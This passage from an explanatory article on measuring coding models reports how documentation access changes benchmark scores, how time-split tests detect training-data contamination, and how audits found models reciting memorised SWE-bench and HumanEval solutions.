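The search found at least part of the right API's documentation for 77.4 percent of the tasks. When it missed, the model almost always failed. But even when the search succeeded with each of four kinds of documentation, as it did on 960 tasks, the model scored 6.4 points lower using search on the full set of documentation than when the researchers supplied that documentation directly. The right passage may have been incomplete, or the other four passages retrieved with it may have distracted the model.

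The search was simple and allowed no second try, and a current agent would probably do better by searching again. Still, the result suggests that an older model given the right page has an advantage it wouldn't have in ordinary use. Newer agents' lead may come partly from skill at finding information, which counts as problem solving even though the information is library knowledge.

### Six models with the same documentation

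Liu and colleagues repeated the selection for five other models, and 1,405 tasks were in all six sets. Every model had failed each of these tasks three times unaided and then received the same documentation, so this comparison comes closest here to measuring ability at equal knowledge.

On the shared tasks, every model scored 17.9 to 25.3 points higher with examples than with signatures. Adding descriptions and source code to a signature and examples changed scores little, from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 1.8. The scores below come from each model's own set of tasks, but the shared tasks make up 81 to 90 percent of each set.

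| Model | No documentation | Signature | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.6% | 59.3% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.7% | 57.6% | 84.2% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 1.1% | 50.5% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.8% | 43.0% | 71.4% |
| OpenCoder-8B | 1.7% | 40.4% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.7% | 17.6% | 39.7% |

All six models score close to zero without documentation, but their scores with it range from 39.7 to 84.8 percent, so they differ widely in how well they use it. Among the three Qwen models, most of the benefit of size came between 7 and 14 billion parameters. On the 1,476 tasks that all three share, the score with full documentation rose from 71.6 percent at 7 billion parameters to 85.0 percent at 14 billion, then only to 85.4 percent at 32 billion.

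None of the models has learned the target API, but a larger model may have learned the rest of pandas better, which would help it write the surrounding code.

These results also can't show how much of recent progress comes from either cause. All six models are small by current standards and far behind Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. They also don't form a sequence of generations, since DeepSeek's model came out after Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and did much worse. The near-zero scores without documentation result from how Liu and colleagues selected the tasks. The rise from 0.8 to 71.4 percent shows how much documentation can help when a model doesn't know a function, but not how often programmers need such functions.

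### Training a model to use documentation

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B further on about 1,500 tasks and tested it on 348 tasks that used different APIs. With full documentation, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from 71.3 to 82.8 percent. A method that included documentation in the training prompts, some of it irrelevant, raised it to 85.3 percent. Without documentation, neither version scored above 2.3 percent.

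The extra training therefore made the model better at using documentation for APIs it had never seen, but taught it almost nothing about the APIs themselves. Some of the improvement came from learning the benchmark's rule against writing a substitute for the target API, which the model did in 6.9 percent of the tasks before training and 0.3 percent after. But training also fixed between 16 and 24 of the 37 failures caused by faulty program logic, depending on the method.

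In a companion experiment, the model's score without documentation was 17.6 points higher when the training tasks used the same APIs as the test tasks than when they used different ones. So training raised this model's scores both by teaching it particular functions and by teaching it to use documentation. The experimenters could separate these effects only because they controlled the training data.

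### Descriptions with the name removed

LibEvoBench also tests models with partial documentation, the short descriptions that raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points when models filled in a missing call. Cipollone and colleagues took these descriptions from the library's documentation, blanked out the API's name, and cut the text off before any list of parameters or examples.

Part of that gain comes from making the task clearer. In the line `model = torch.____`, many calls would be valid Python, so even a programmer who knew all of PyTorch might guess wrong. Describing the function as one that optimizes a model for speed narrows the choice to `torch.compile`. The description clarifies what the original programmer wanted, but the model still has to recall the name. The 10 to 20 points therefore reflect both a clearer task and prompted recall, and don't show what a model could do with the full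 documentation.

This would explain why descriptions helped much more in LibEvoBench than in NovelAPIBench, where they added only 2.4 points. The LibEvoBench models already knew most of the names and needed help choosing one. In NovelAPIBench, the task already included a description of what the code should do, but the models didn't know the name.

In another version of the LibEvoBench task, the prompt gave the API's name and the models had to supply the parameters. On PyTorch calls that depend on the version, GPT-4.1 supplied 84.0 percent of the parameters and GPT-5.5 supplied 89.2 percent, a difference of 5.2 points. When the prompt didn't give the name, GPT-4.1 named 62.9 percent of the APIs correctly and GPT-5.5 named 90.4 percent, a difference of 27.5 points. The two tests use different measures and partly different APIs, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that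 much of GPT-5.5's advantage on these calls came from naming more APIs correctly.

### Documentation that agents don't open

Giving a model documentation can have a very different effect from letting it look the documentation up. As noted earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch prompts and never used it. That was a code-completion test, but Vercel found a similar problem with a working coding agent in January 2026. Vercel makes Next.js, so it has an interest in showing that agents can use the framework well. Its post also promotes a command that installs the documentation it tested.

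The tasks focused on Next.js 16 features missing from the models' training data. Vercel offered the documentation either as a skill, which the agent could choose to open, or through AGENTS.md, a project file that agents read automatically. The file contained an index that listed where to find each page of the documentation.

| Documentation | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Skill available | 53% |
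| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% |

In 56 percent of cases, the agent never opened the skill, and having it available didn't improve the pass rate. When Vercel told the agent to use it, the results depended on the wording of the instruction. In one task, an agent told to start by reading the documentation wrote the page correctly but missed a required change to the project's settings. An agent told to start by looking around the project got both right.

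The agent passed every task when it had the index, so its failures on these tasks without the index came from information it lacked or didn't look for. Vercel had chosen tasks where such failures were likely, and it allowed retries.

Agents do read some documentation in ordinary work. Gao and Chen found that 63 percent of the Claude Code sessions they sampled and 37 percent of the Codex sessions used at least one documentation file. But most of those files were plans and working notes, so this is weak evidence that agents check how a library works.

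### Older and newer agents on Next.js

Next.js's public results page, *AI Agent Evaluations*, covers many more models. An agent passes a task if any of four attempts succeeds. A second score adds the tasks the agent passed only with the documentation.

| Model | Last tested (2026) | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | April 6 | 18% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | April 6 | 36% | 64% |
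| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 6 | 43% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 6 | 57% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 68% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Current set | 100% | 100% |

With documentation, Opus 4.6 still scores 25 points below Fable 5.1, but this gap may come from tasks it never ran rather than from a difference in ability. The page counts tasks that an agent has never run as failures, and its maintainers have added tasks since the spring. The percentages are consistent with a set of 28 tasks, of which 75 percent is 21. Eight of the 18 agents last tested before September score exactly 75 percent with documentation, and none of the 18 scores higher. The most likely explanation is that these eight passed all 21 tasks they attempted and never ran the other seven.

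Documentation closed the gap between some model generations. Opus 4.6, with training data to August 2025, passed 16 tasks unaided, and Opus 4.8, with data to January 2026, passed 19. With documentation, both passed all 21. This is what one would expect if newer knowledge had produced the gain, although Opus 4.7, released between them, did no better than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 may also still differ on harder tasks.

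Results for other pairs were more mixed. Sonnet 4.6 was two tasks ahead of Sonnet 4.5 without documentation and three ahead with it. Opus 4.6 was four tasks ahead of Sonnet 4.6 without documentation, even though Sonnet 4.6 has the later training cutoff, but the two were level with documentation. Documentation can therefore make up for differences in knowledge that aren't due to how recent the training data are. A larger model may have retained more of its training data.

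### When newer models gain more

Google got a different result when it tested its models on programs that use its Gemini service. Google's *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* reports how the models did with and without a skill containing current instructions. Google sells access to the service and publishes the skill. It failed any answer that used one of its old software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that programs use to call the service.

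According to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28.2 percent of 117 tasks without the skill and 96.6 percent with it. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash passed 6.8 percent without it. The older Gemini 2.5 models improved far less with the skill, which Google attributes to their weaker reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro have the same published cutoff, so this difference is hard to explain by newer training data.

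The length of the documentation may have contributed, though. Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a summary of a talk about the project, says that Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to 70 percent after the developers shortened the skill. An older model may do badly even with documentation because the documentation is too long for it, and a shorter version might close much of the gap with newer models.

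The same talk gives an example of newer training partly replacing the skill. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed more than 70 percent of the tasks without the skill, which the speaker credited to a later training cutoff and additional training on example answers. It still needed the skill to reach 90 percent.

### Tasks where more reading barely helps

Documentation has less to add when an agent can read the code. In one experiment in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), a permissions function checked a list of rules in order and returned the first match. It was supposed to apply the rules by priority, with a refusal overriding a permission of equal priority. Only the description contained this information, and descriptions helped in cases like this. A description that merely restated readable code added nothing, even for a real file of 423 lines.

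*Code-QA-Bench* (2026), a test of questions about well-known Python libraries, supports the same conclusion. On questions that need the documentation for a complete answer, supplying it raised the average score from about 0.86 to 0.93 out of 1. Access to the code had already raised scores by about three times as much, compared with answering from memory. An agent repairing a repository can read the code from the start, so missing documentation is less likely to explain its failures than it would be in a test where the agent sees only a short prompt.

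*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), a report published by the Rails project, tested this on a real application built with Ruby on Rails, a long-established web framework. Each of the 21 tasks has a suitable Rails API, but the hidden tests accept any code that behaves correctly. The models usually wrote their own solution instead of using the API. DeepSeek V4 Flash used the intended API in 8 percent of its runs and Claude Fable 5 in 35 percent. These rates differ fourfold, while the two models' success rates differed by a factor of only 1.4.

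Kryukov and Petrov gave one of the cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna, the Rails guides and API documentation. It used the intended APIs more often, but its success rate barely changed. Without the documentation, letting it reason for longer raised its success rate from 73 to about 86 percent, and to 89 percent at the highest reasoning setting they tried.

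## Whether scores hold on tasks published after training

Documentation can supply information missing from an older model's training data, but it can't remove answers that a newer model has memorized. A time-split test avoids memorized answers by using tasks that didn't exist when the developer collected the training data. If a model does well on tasks from before its training cutoff and much worse on later ones, exposure to the earlier tasks during training probably explains some of its success on them.

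### How the test works

The tester first dates each task, using the day of the contest for a contest problem and the day the fix became public for a repository repair. The tester then looks up the training cutoff and compares the model's scores on tasks published before and after that date.

The two groups also have to be equally hard. Suppose a model has memorized nothing and solves 80 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard ones, whatever their date. If 70 percent of the older tasks are easy but only 40 percent of the newer ones are, the model scores 68 percent on the older tasks and 56 percent on the newer. This 12-point drop has nothing to do with training data. Comparing easy tasks with easy and hard with hard removes it:

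$$D = \sum_k w_k\,(B_k - A_k)$$

*B<sub>k</sub>* and *A<sub>k</sub>* are the scores on tasks of difficulty *k* published before and after the cutoff, and the weights *w<sub>k</sub>* add up to 1. In the example, *D* is zero. This adjustment is easy for contest problems because contest sites publish difficulty ratings, but repository repairs seldom come with a rating.

### GPT-4 on old and new puzzles

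In March 2023, Horace He posted on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues followed this up with a much larger study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both with a training cutoff of September 2021. They collected 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it, along with 765 earlier and 72 later puzzles from Project Euler, a site of mathematical problems that people normally solve by writing a program.

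For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories, as a rough measure of how many copies of the solution the training data might hold. They then estimated how a model's chance of passing depended on that count and on the problem's difficulty. More mentions would go with higher scores both before and after the training cutoff if popular problems were simply easier, but only before it if the models remembered solutions.

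The table shows how much the odds of passing rose with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of mentions.

| Model | Site | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Codeforces | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Codeforces | 2.5% | 1.4% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 | Project Euler | 47.8% | Solved none |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Project Euler | 27.7% (not significant) | Solved none |

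Odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. If the chance of passing starts at 50 percent, a 4.5 percent rise in the odds brings it to 51.1 percent, and a 47.8 percent rise brings it to 59.6 percent. So the effect on Codeforces was real but small, at least for each step in popularity, and the effect on Project Euler was large.

The Project Euler result is good evidence that GPT-4 had memorized some answers, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 couldn't have written programs to solve the puzzles. Roberts and colleagues asked the models for the final number, not for a program that would calculate it. Many of the puzzles need a long calculation, so a model that couldn't run code could hardly answer them except from memory.

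The final version of *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* also compared the mix of topics and difficulty ratings before and after the cutoff and found no significant change. GPT-4 still passed tests on some of the newer Codeforces problems, and did better on the easier ones, as a human programmer would, so memory accounts for only part of its success on Codeforces.

### LiveCodeBench's moving window

LiveCodeBench extended the method to 52 models. Testers can choose the range of contest dates from which to draw problems. If a developer gives no training cutoff, they use the model's release date.

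Some of the drops that Jain and colleagues found were large. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60 percent of LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month they give for its release. Mistral's coding model Codestral fell from 36.5 percent on problems published up to January 2024 to 28.3 percent on later ones. GPT-4o's scores also dropped on LeetCode problems published after its official cutoff.

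On AtCoder problems, by contrast, all the models' scores stayed fairly stable, and GPT-4 Turbo's didn't vary significantly from month to month. Exposure therefore seems to have raised only some models' scores, and only on LeetCode, perhaps because people repost LeetCode solutions more often. The data are also noisy, because a two-month window held only about 40 LeetCode problems, which gives a score near 50 percent a standard error of about 8 points. Chance could easily explain a 10-point dip in one window, but a fall from 60 percent to zero is far too large for that.

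Using only newer problems also changed the gaps between models. DeepSeek's 33B instruction-tuned model was 4.3 points behind GPT-4 Turbo on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, but 16.2 points behind on LiveCodeBench problems published since September 2023. Contamination or narrow training on HumanEval-like exercises might explain the wider gap, but harder problems can also separate models that score similarly on easy ones.

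### Fresh repository tasks in 2025 and 2026

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to repository repair in *SWE-rebench*. Their software continually collects new tasks from GitHub, and they use the latest for a public leaderboard. According to Paper Notes' summary of the paper, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7 percent of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3 percent of tasks from March and April 2025.

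A gap of similar size remained a year later. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reported that the leading models all scored around 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026. On February's fresh tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard, at 65.3 percent.

Scores on fresh tasks had moved by about as much between January and February, so this 15-point gap may not be due to contamination. The January figures come from AI-Radar (2026) and, for Kimi K2.5, from SWE-rebench itself.

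| Model | January 2026 tasks | February 2026 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |

These are the same models one month apart, so newer training data can't explain the difference in scores. There were 48 tasks in January and 57 different ones in February. SWE-rebench had also removed a limit of 80 steps per task, dropped its worked demonstrations, and, for some tasks, begun telling models the names of functions that the hidden tests call. Since changes like these can move every score by 13 points or more, the gap between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-rebench is very weak evidence of how much contamination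 there is.

Fresh tasks are more useful for comparing models with one another. On the February tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 60.7 percent, barely above the 60.0 percent of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored 59.9 percent, against 44.7 percent for the slightly larger Qwen3-Coder-480B. The training data of both Qwen models almost certainly ended before February, so leaked fixes are unlikely to explain the 15-point lead, although 57 tasks is a small sample.

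Benchmark tasks soon become older than the training cutoffs of new models. SWE-bench-Live (2025), a similar benchmark, had 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories by June 2025, the earliest from 2024. All of them predate the training cutoff of Claude Opus 4.6, so only later additions can be a fresh test for it or its successors. SWE-rebench's February tasks are also too old to be a fresh test for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data run past February.

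Scores on the original tasks have nearly reached the maximum. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97 percent in September, and Vals AI has archived the benchmark. Some testers now use code that was never public. Specific Labs licensed private code from other businesses for its *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), on which Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8 percent. Private code rules out leaked answers more firmly than a publication date after the model's training does. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, and they differ greatly from those in SWE-bench, so the gap between 97 and 38.8 percent doesn't measure contamination.

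### Where a model's knowledge really ends

A time-split test divides tasks at the published cutoff, which may be the wrong place. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimated effective cutoffs from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>N</sub>*, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

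If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar or more predictable. The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They defined the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month whose versions had the lowest perplexity.

For the RedPajamas model, that month was in mid-2019, even though its training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia pages in the data were versions from before 2023. Recent web crawls still pick up old copies of pages, and the software that removes duplicates often misses copies that differ slightly. For some models also tested on *New York Times* articles, which don't go through many versions, the effective cutoff on those articles matched the known end of the data.

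Contest problems are like the news articles, since no model can have been trained on one before it existed. Library documentation is more like Wikipedia, because old manuals and example code stay online after each release. A model with a 2026 cutoff could therefore be most accurate about the 2023 version of a library. The published cutoff is reasonable for judging whether answers could have leaked into the training data, but poor for judging which library versions the data covers well. LibEvoBench's scores on evolving APIs started to fall well before the cutoff.

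Setting a model's training cutoff too late can also make a drop in its scores look smaller than it is. Suppose a model solves 70 percent of the tasks it has seen and 50 percent of those it hasn't. If half of the tasks labelled as published before the cutoff were published after its training data ends, it scores 60 percent on that group, and the drop appears to be 10 points instead of 20.

A model's training data can also extend past its stated cutoff, because developers continue to train it after the main stage, sometimes on newer material. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Roberts and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo's may have included more, which would be consistent with the faint effect of GitHub mentions on its later scores. The release date is a safer dividing line, but *LLMLagBench* treats it as a firm limit only for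 models whose weights anyone can download, since a company can keep changing a model that runs on its own servers.

### New tasks with old contents

A task published after training may still closely resemble an older one. Contest authors reuse ideas, and a project may fix a bug this year that a similar project fixed in 2019. A model that has memorized the earlier solution has an advantage on the new task, so scores drop less after the training cutoff than they would if the tasks were new in substance.

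Scores can also decline gradually instead of dropping at the cutoff. Jo and colleagues found that models did worse on more recent coding problems regardless of how hard human experts rated them, and suggest this is because less training data exists for recent problems. This is plausible, since people have had more time to publish solutions and explanations for older problems. But human ratings might also miss whatever makes some newer problems hard for a model.

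Testing models on tasks published after their training rules out leaked answers but barely controls for library knowledge, because a new task can depend on an older library. This is the method's biggest limitation for measuring the effect of newer library data. Suppose a project reports a bug in February 2026, and the fix needs `np.trapezoid`, which NumPy introduced in 2024. A model with training data up to 2025 can't have seen the fix, but it can have learned the function. A model with data up to 2023 has seen neither. If the newer model solves the task and the older one fails, the reason isn't a leaked answer, but it may be that only the newer model's training data covered the function.

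### When the drop disappears

A model's scores may not drop on newer questions even if it has read the source of every older one. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Test of Time*, using mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. They used a language model to turn theorems from the papers into 1,643 questions, each requiring more than five steps of reasoning. The eight models they tested scored an average of 2.19 points higher on questions from after their training cutoffs.

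The researchers then blanked out important words in the abstracts of some of the same papers and had three of the models fill them in. This time, scores were 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers published after the cutoff. The drop was 3.5 to 5.3 points for three other models tested on papers from an earlier study. A model can fill a gap in a sentence if it has memorized the sentence, but this helps little with a question worded nothing like the paper.

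Rewording had the same effect on coding problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both did worse on original LiveCodeBench problems from after their training cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the original solutions still worked, and neither model showed a clear drop on the reworded versions. Rewording had less effect on questions about news events, where GPT-4o mini's drop shrank only from 7.6 points to 5.0.

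Another check used OLMo 2, a model with public training data, and 40 papers that were certainly in those data. Influence functions estimate which training documents contributed most to an answer. Out of 10,000 documents, the paper a question came from ranked first for 77.5 percent of the fill-in questions but only 17.5 percent of the reasoning questions. So the absence of a drop in scores can't show that a model never saw the material.

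A missing drop can still be informative about the score. If having read a paper doesn't help a model answer a question, it doesn't inflate the model's result. But a missing drop may also come from two effects that cancel out. The researchers suspect that recent papers include more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier. If those questions were 5 points easier, a true drop of 3 points would look like a rise of 2. The agreement among the eight models does little to rule this out, because they all answered questions from the same papers, and an easier batch would raise all their scores.

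### Two models and three periods

Testing two models on the same tasks solves much of the difficulty problem, since a harder batch lowers both scores. The models need different cutoffs, so that the tasks fall into three periods: before both cutoffs, between them, and after both. For each period *p*, the tester calculates the newer model's lead,

$$G_p = N_p - O_p$$

where *N<sub>p</sub>* is the newer model's score and *O<sub>p</sub>* the older one's.

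The numbers below are invented, and each row assumes that the models differ in only one way. Both models normally solve 70 percent of tasks. In the first row, the newer model is better at problem solving and solves 80 percent. In the second row, each model solves 85 percent of the tasks whose published solutions were in its training data. In the third row, 10 percent of tasks in the middle period and 20 percent of tasks in the last period need functions that libraries released between the two models' cutoffs. As in the earlier 100-task example, a model solves 65 percent of these tasks if it knows the functions and 20 percent if it doesn't.

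| Only difference between the models | Before both cutoffs | Between the cutoffs | After both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 70 → 80 (+10) | 70 → 80 (+10) | 70 → 80 (+10) |
| Leaked answers | 85 → 85 (0) | 70 → 85 (+15) | 70 → 70 (0) |
| Library coverage | 70 → 70 (0) | 65 → 69.5 (+4.5) | 60 → 69 (+9) |

Better problem solving gives the newer model the same lead in every period. Leaked answers give it a lead only in the middle period, when its training data could include the solutions and the older model's couldn't. Training data about newer library functions gives it no lead on the oldest tasks, but gives it one that starts in the middle period and continues through the newest tasks, because programmers keep using functions from the middle period after both models' data end.

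The last row also shows that testing only one model can mislead, because the older model's score falls from 70 to 60 percent even though no answers leaked. The newer model's 9-point lead on completely fresh tasks does not come from better problem solving, although it could be mistaken for it.

Real models will differ in several ways at once. If the newer model leads by 10, 25 and 10 points in the three periods, that would suggest better problem solving plus leaked answers. Leads of 10, 14.5 and 19 would suggest better problem solving plus coverage. Testers can check for coverage by recording which functions each task needs, since coverage should help mainly with newer functions. The first period isn't a perfect baseline, because the newer model's training data may include more copies of the old solutions. As in an open-book comparison, the tasks also need to be hard enough for both models.

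The test could use 860 Python tasks from the SWE-rebench leaderboard, which Harbor, a site that distributes benchmarks, offers in monthly groups. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 would be a good pair to compare because their published cutoffs are five months apart. But each period would need several months of tasks. If two models get different results on a quarter of the tasks and one leads by 10 points, the standard error of that lead is about 6.5 points with 57 tasks, roughly a month's worth, and 2.8 with 300. One month's tasks would therefore be too few to reliably distinguish a 10-point lead from a 19-point one.

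Comparing two models with the same training cutoff, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, would be a useful check on the method. There is no period between their cutoffs, so the newer model's lead should be about the same on tasks from before and after June 2026. If its lead were much larger on the older tasks, the most likely explanation would be that its training had included more solutions to those tasks, despite the unchanged cutoff.

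## Whether models have memorised benchmark tasks, and how they do when the tasks are rewritten

Publication dates show only whether a task could have been in a model's training data. Testers can check for memorisation more directly by prompting the model to reproduce the solution, or by rewriting the task so that having memorised the original helps less.

### Reciting SWE-bench fixes

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what other models had memorised. GPT-5 received each task's number, description, gold patch and hidden tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what another model had memorised about the task. It could change its approach after every turn and write the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer revealed. Because GPT-5's prompts might have given the answer away, a second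 judge checked the strongest cases for this, and people then reviewed the ones that OpenAI published.

Gemini 3 Flash received only the number of one task, django-11099. Django's rule for valid usernames accepted a name with a line break at the end, and the fix changes the last characters of a pattern:

```python
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'     # before
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'    # after
```

Gemini wrote out this change for both places where Django needed it, with the correct line numbers. A good programmer could work out the new pattern, but nobody could work out the line numbers without the file. Gemini got the issue's title slightly wrong, so even a clear case of memorization may not be a perfect copy.

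Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar with a task from the astronomy library Astropy. It named the right file and method and quoted a comment and the code beneath it. OpenAI counts this as strong contamination, but a model that had memorized only the old source file could have given the same answer. The quoted lines were already in Astropy before the fix, which only deletes them, and the prompt described what the fix was meant to stop.

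GPT-5.2 was the third model tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce from memory, so the audit shows contamination in all three but not its extent.

The same audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks it examined. Besides the tests that were too narrow, 18.8 percent of the tasks had tests for things the description never mentioned. In sympy-18199, for example, the original code change fixed three issues in a mathematics library. The description mentions only one, but the hidden tests check all three.

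These flaws make very high scores suspicious. About 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark, are flawed, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6 percent. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97 percent. If that run covered all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the 82. An obvious explanation is that it remembered the original fixes, but a strong model can also guess some names from a project's conventions. OpenAI also chose these tasks because o3 failed to solve them consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them occasionally.

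### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It had also found some contamination when it questioned models about that benchmark, but less often, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation because of broken tasks, not because of memorization. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to the code then examined these, and a researcher made the final judgment, confirming 200 as broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249 broken tasks. OpenAI based its estimate of about 30 percent on these counts.

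Broken tasks can lower scores, when overly narrow tests reject correct solutions, or raise them, when tests check too little and accept incomplete ones. The engineers chose tests that check too little as the main problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark. Adding or subtracting 30 points therefore wouldn't correct a SWE-Bench Pro score. The flaws also don't by themselves favour newer models, unless those models have seen the missing details.

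### Finding the faulty file without the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) measured memorisation across whole sets of tasks. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On 245 similar tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy, PyTorch and pandas, the best models named a correct file for only a little over half.

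A model can sometimes name the file without having seen the fix. Anyone who knows Django can easily guess the file for an issue about `ModelBackend.authenticate()`, because programmers import `ModelBackend` from `django.contrib.auth.backends`. The researchers repeated the comparison without the issues that contained file paths or import lines, and the gap remained. But this filter leaves class names in place, so ordinary knowledge of Django would still help.

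Comparisons within SWE-bench's own twelve projects are more informative. Liang and colleagues also tested models on 200 SWE-bench tasks from outside the Verified set and on 217 newer issues, mostly from after the period SWE-bench covers. o3's accuracy fell from 76 percent on Verified to 69 percent on the other SWE-bench tasks and 59 percent on the newer issues. The drop from 76 to 69 may not be due to memorisation, since engineers had picked the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions. Neither of the other two groups was selected this way, yet all ten models scored 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the newer issues than on the other SWE-bench tasks. General knowledge of the projects can't easily explain that gap.

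In a harder test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that a fix changes and asked each model to write them, given the rest of the file, the issue and the functions' names. They counted how many runs of five consecutive tokens in the model's code also appeared in the real fixed code. Claude Opus 4 had the highest overlap.

| Tasks | Overlap with the real code, Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.9% |
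| Other SWE-bench tasks | 28.7% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 18.2% |
| Other popular projects | 13.9% |

On the newer issues, most models' code also looked more like the faulty function than the repaired one, as would be expected if the models' training data included the file but ended before the fix.

Finally, the researchers showed models the lines just before each change and let them continue. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6 percent of the Verified tasks, compared with 12.1 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The absolute rates mean little, because some of these passages may be short and easy to guess and the test had no comparison group. But the increase between the two Claude models suggests that the newer one remembered more of the benchmark. OpenAI's models show no such increase, with 18.4 percent for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and 17.4 percent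 for GPT-4.1, released about a year later.

### Base models that keep writing

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a way to get models to recite memorised text without asking them to. They tested four base models, which have been through the main stage of training but haven't yet learned to follow instructions. Testers usually show a base model a few solved problems and then a new one, and cut it off after its answer, but Qin and colleagues let the models keep generating text.

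After answering problem 66 of HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with the official solution. It also reproduced the original's misspelling "examble". Base models normally continue with more problems in the same format, but this one could have invented them instead of reproducing HumanEval's.

The researchers counted a problem as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole problem, including any answer options, and the official answer. For HumanEval, this means the complete description and the complete reference program. They ignored differences in capitalisation and spacing, but didn't count paraphrases or different programs that would pass the tests. They also excluded every problem that was in the prompt.

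| Base model | Developer | HumanEval problems recited |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Baidu | 96.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | Xiaomi | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | DeepSeek | 9.1% |
| Hy3-preview-Base | Tencent | 6.7% |

HumanEval has been public since 2021, so all four developers could have collected it. A later training cutoff therefore can't explain the difference between 96.3 and 9.1 percent. The difference presumably comes from how the developers chose and filtered their data, or how often the problems were repeated in it.

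Even such a strict rule can produce a false match. WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one can write the other. Each of the four models appeared to recite 12.6 to 14.4 percent of the test, but Qin and colleagues don't count this as evidence of leakage. The rule can also miss leakage, because a model may have been trained on a problem without ever reproducing it.

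### How many points a leaked task adds

If a model reproduces a solution from memory, the problem must have been in its training data, but the model might have been able to solve it anyway, just as someone who has memorised the answer to 7 × 8 might also be able to work it out.

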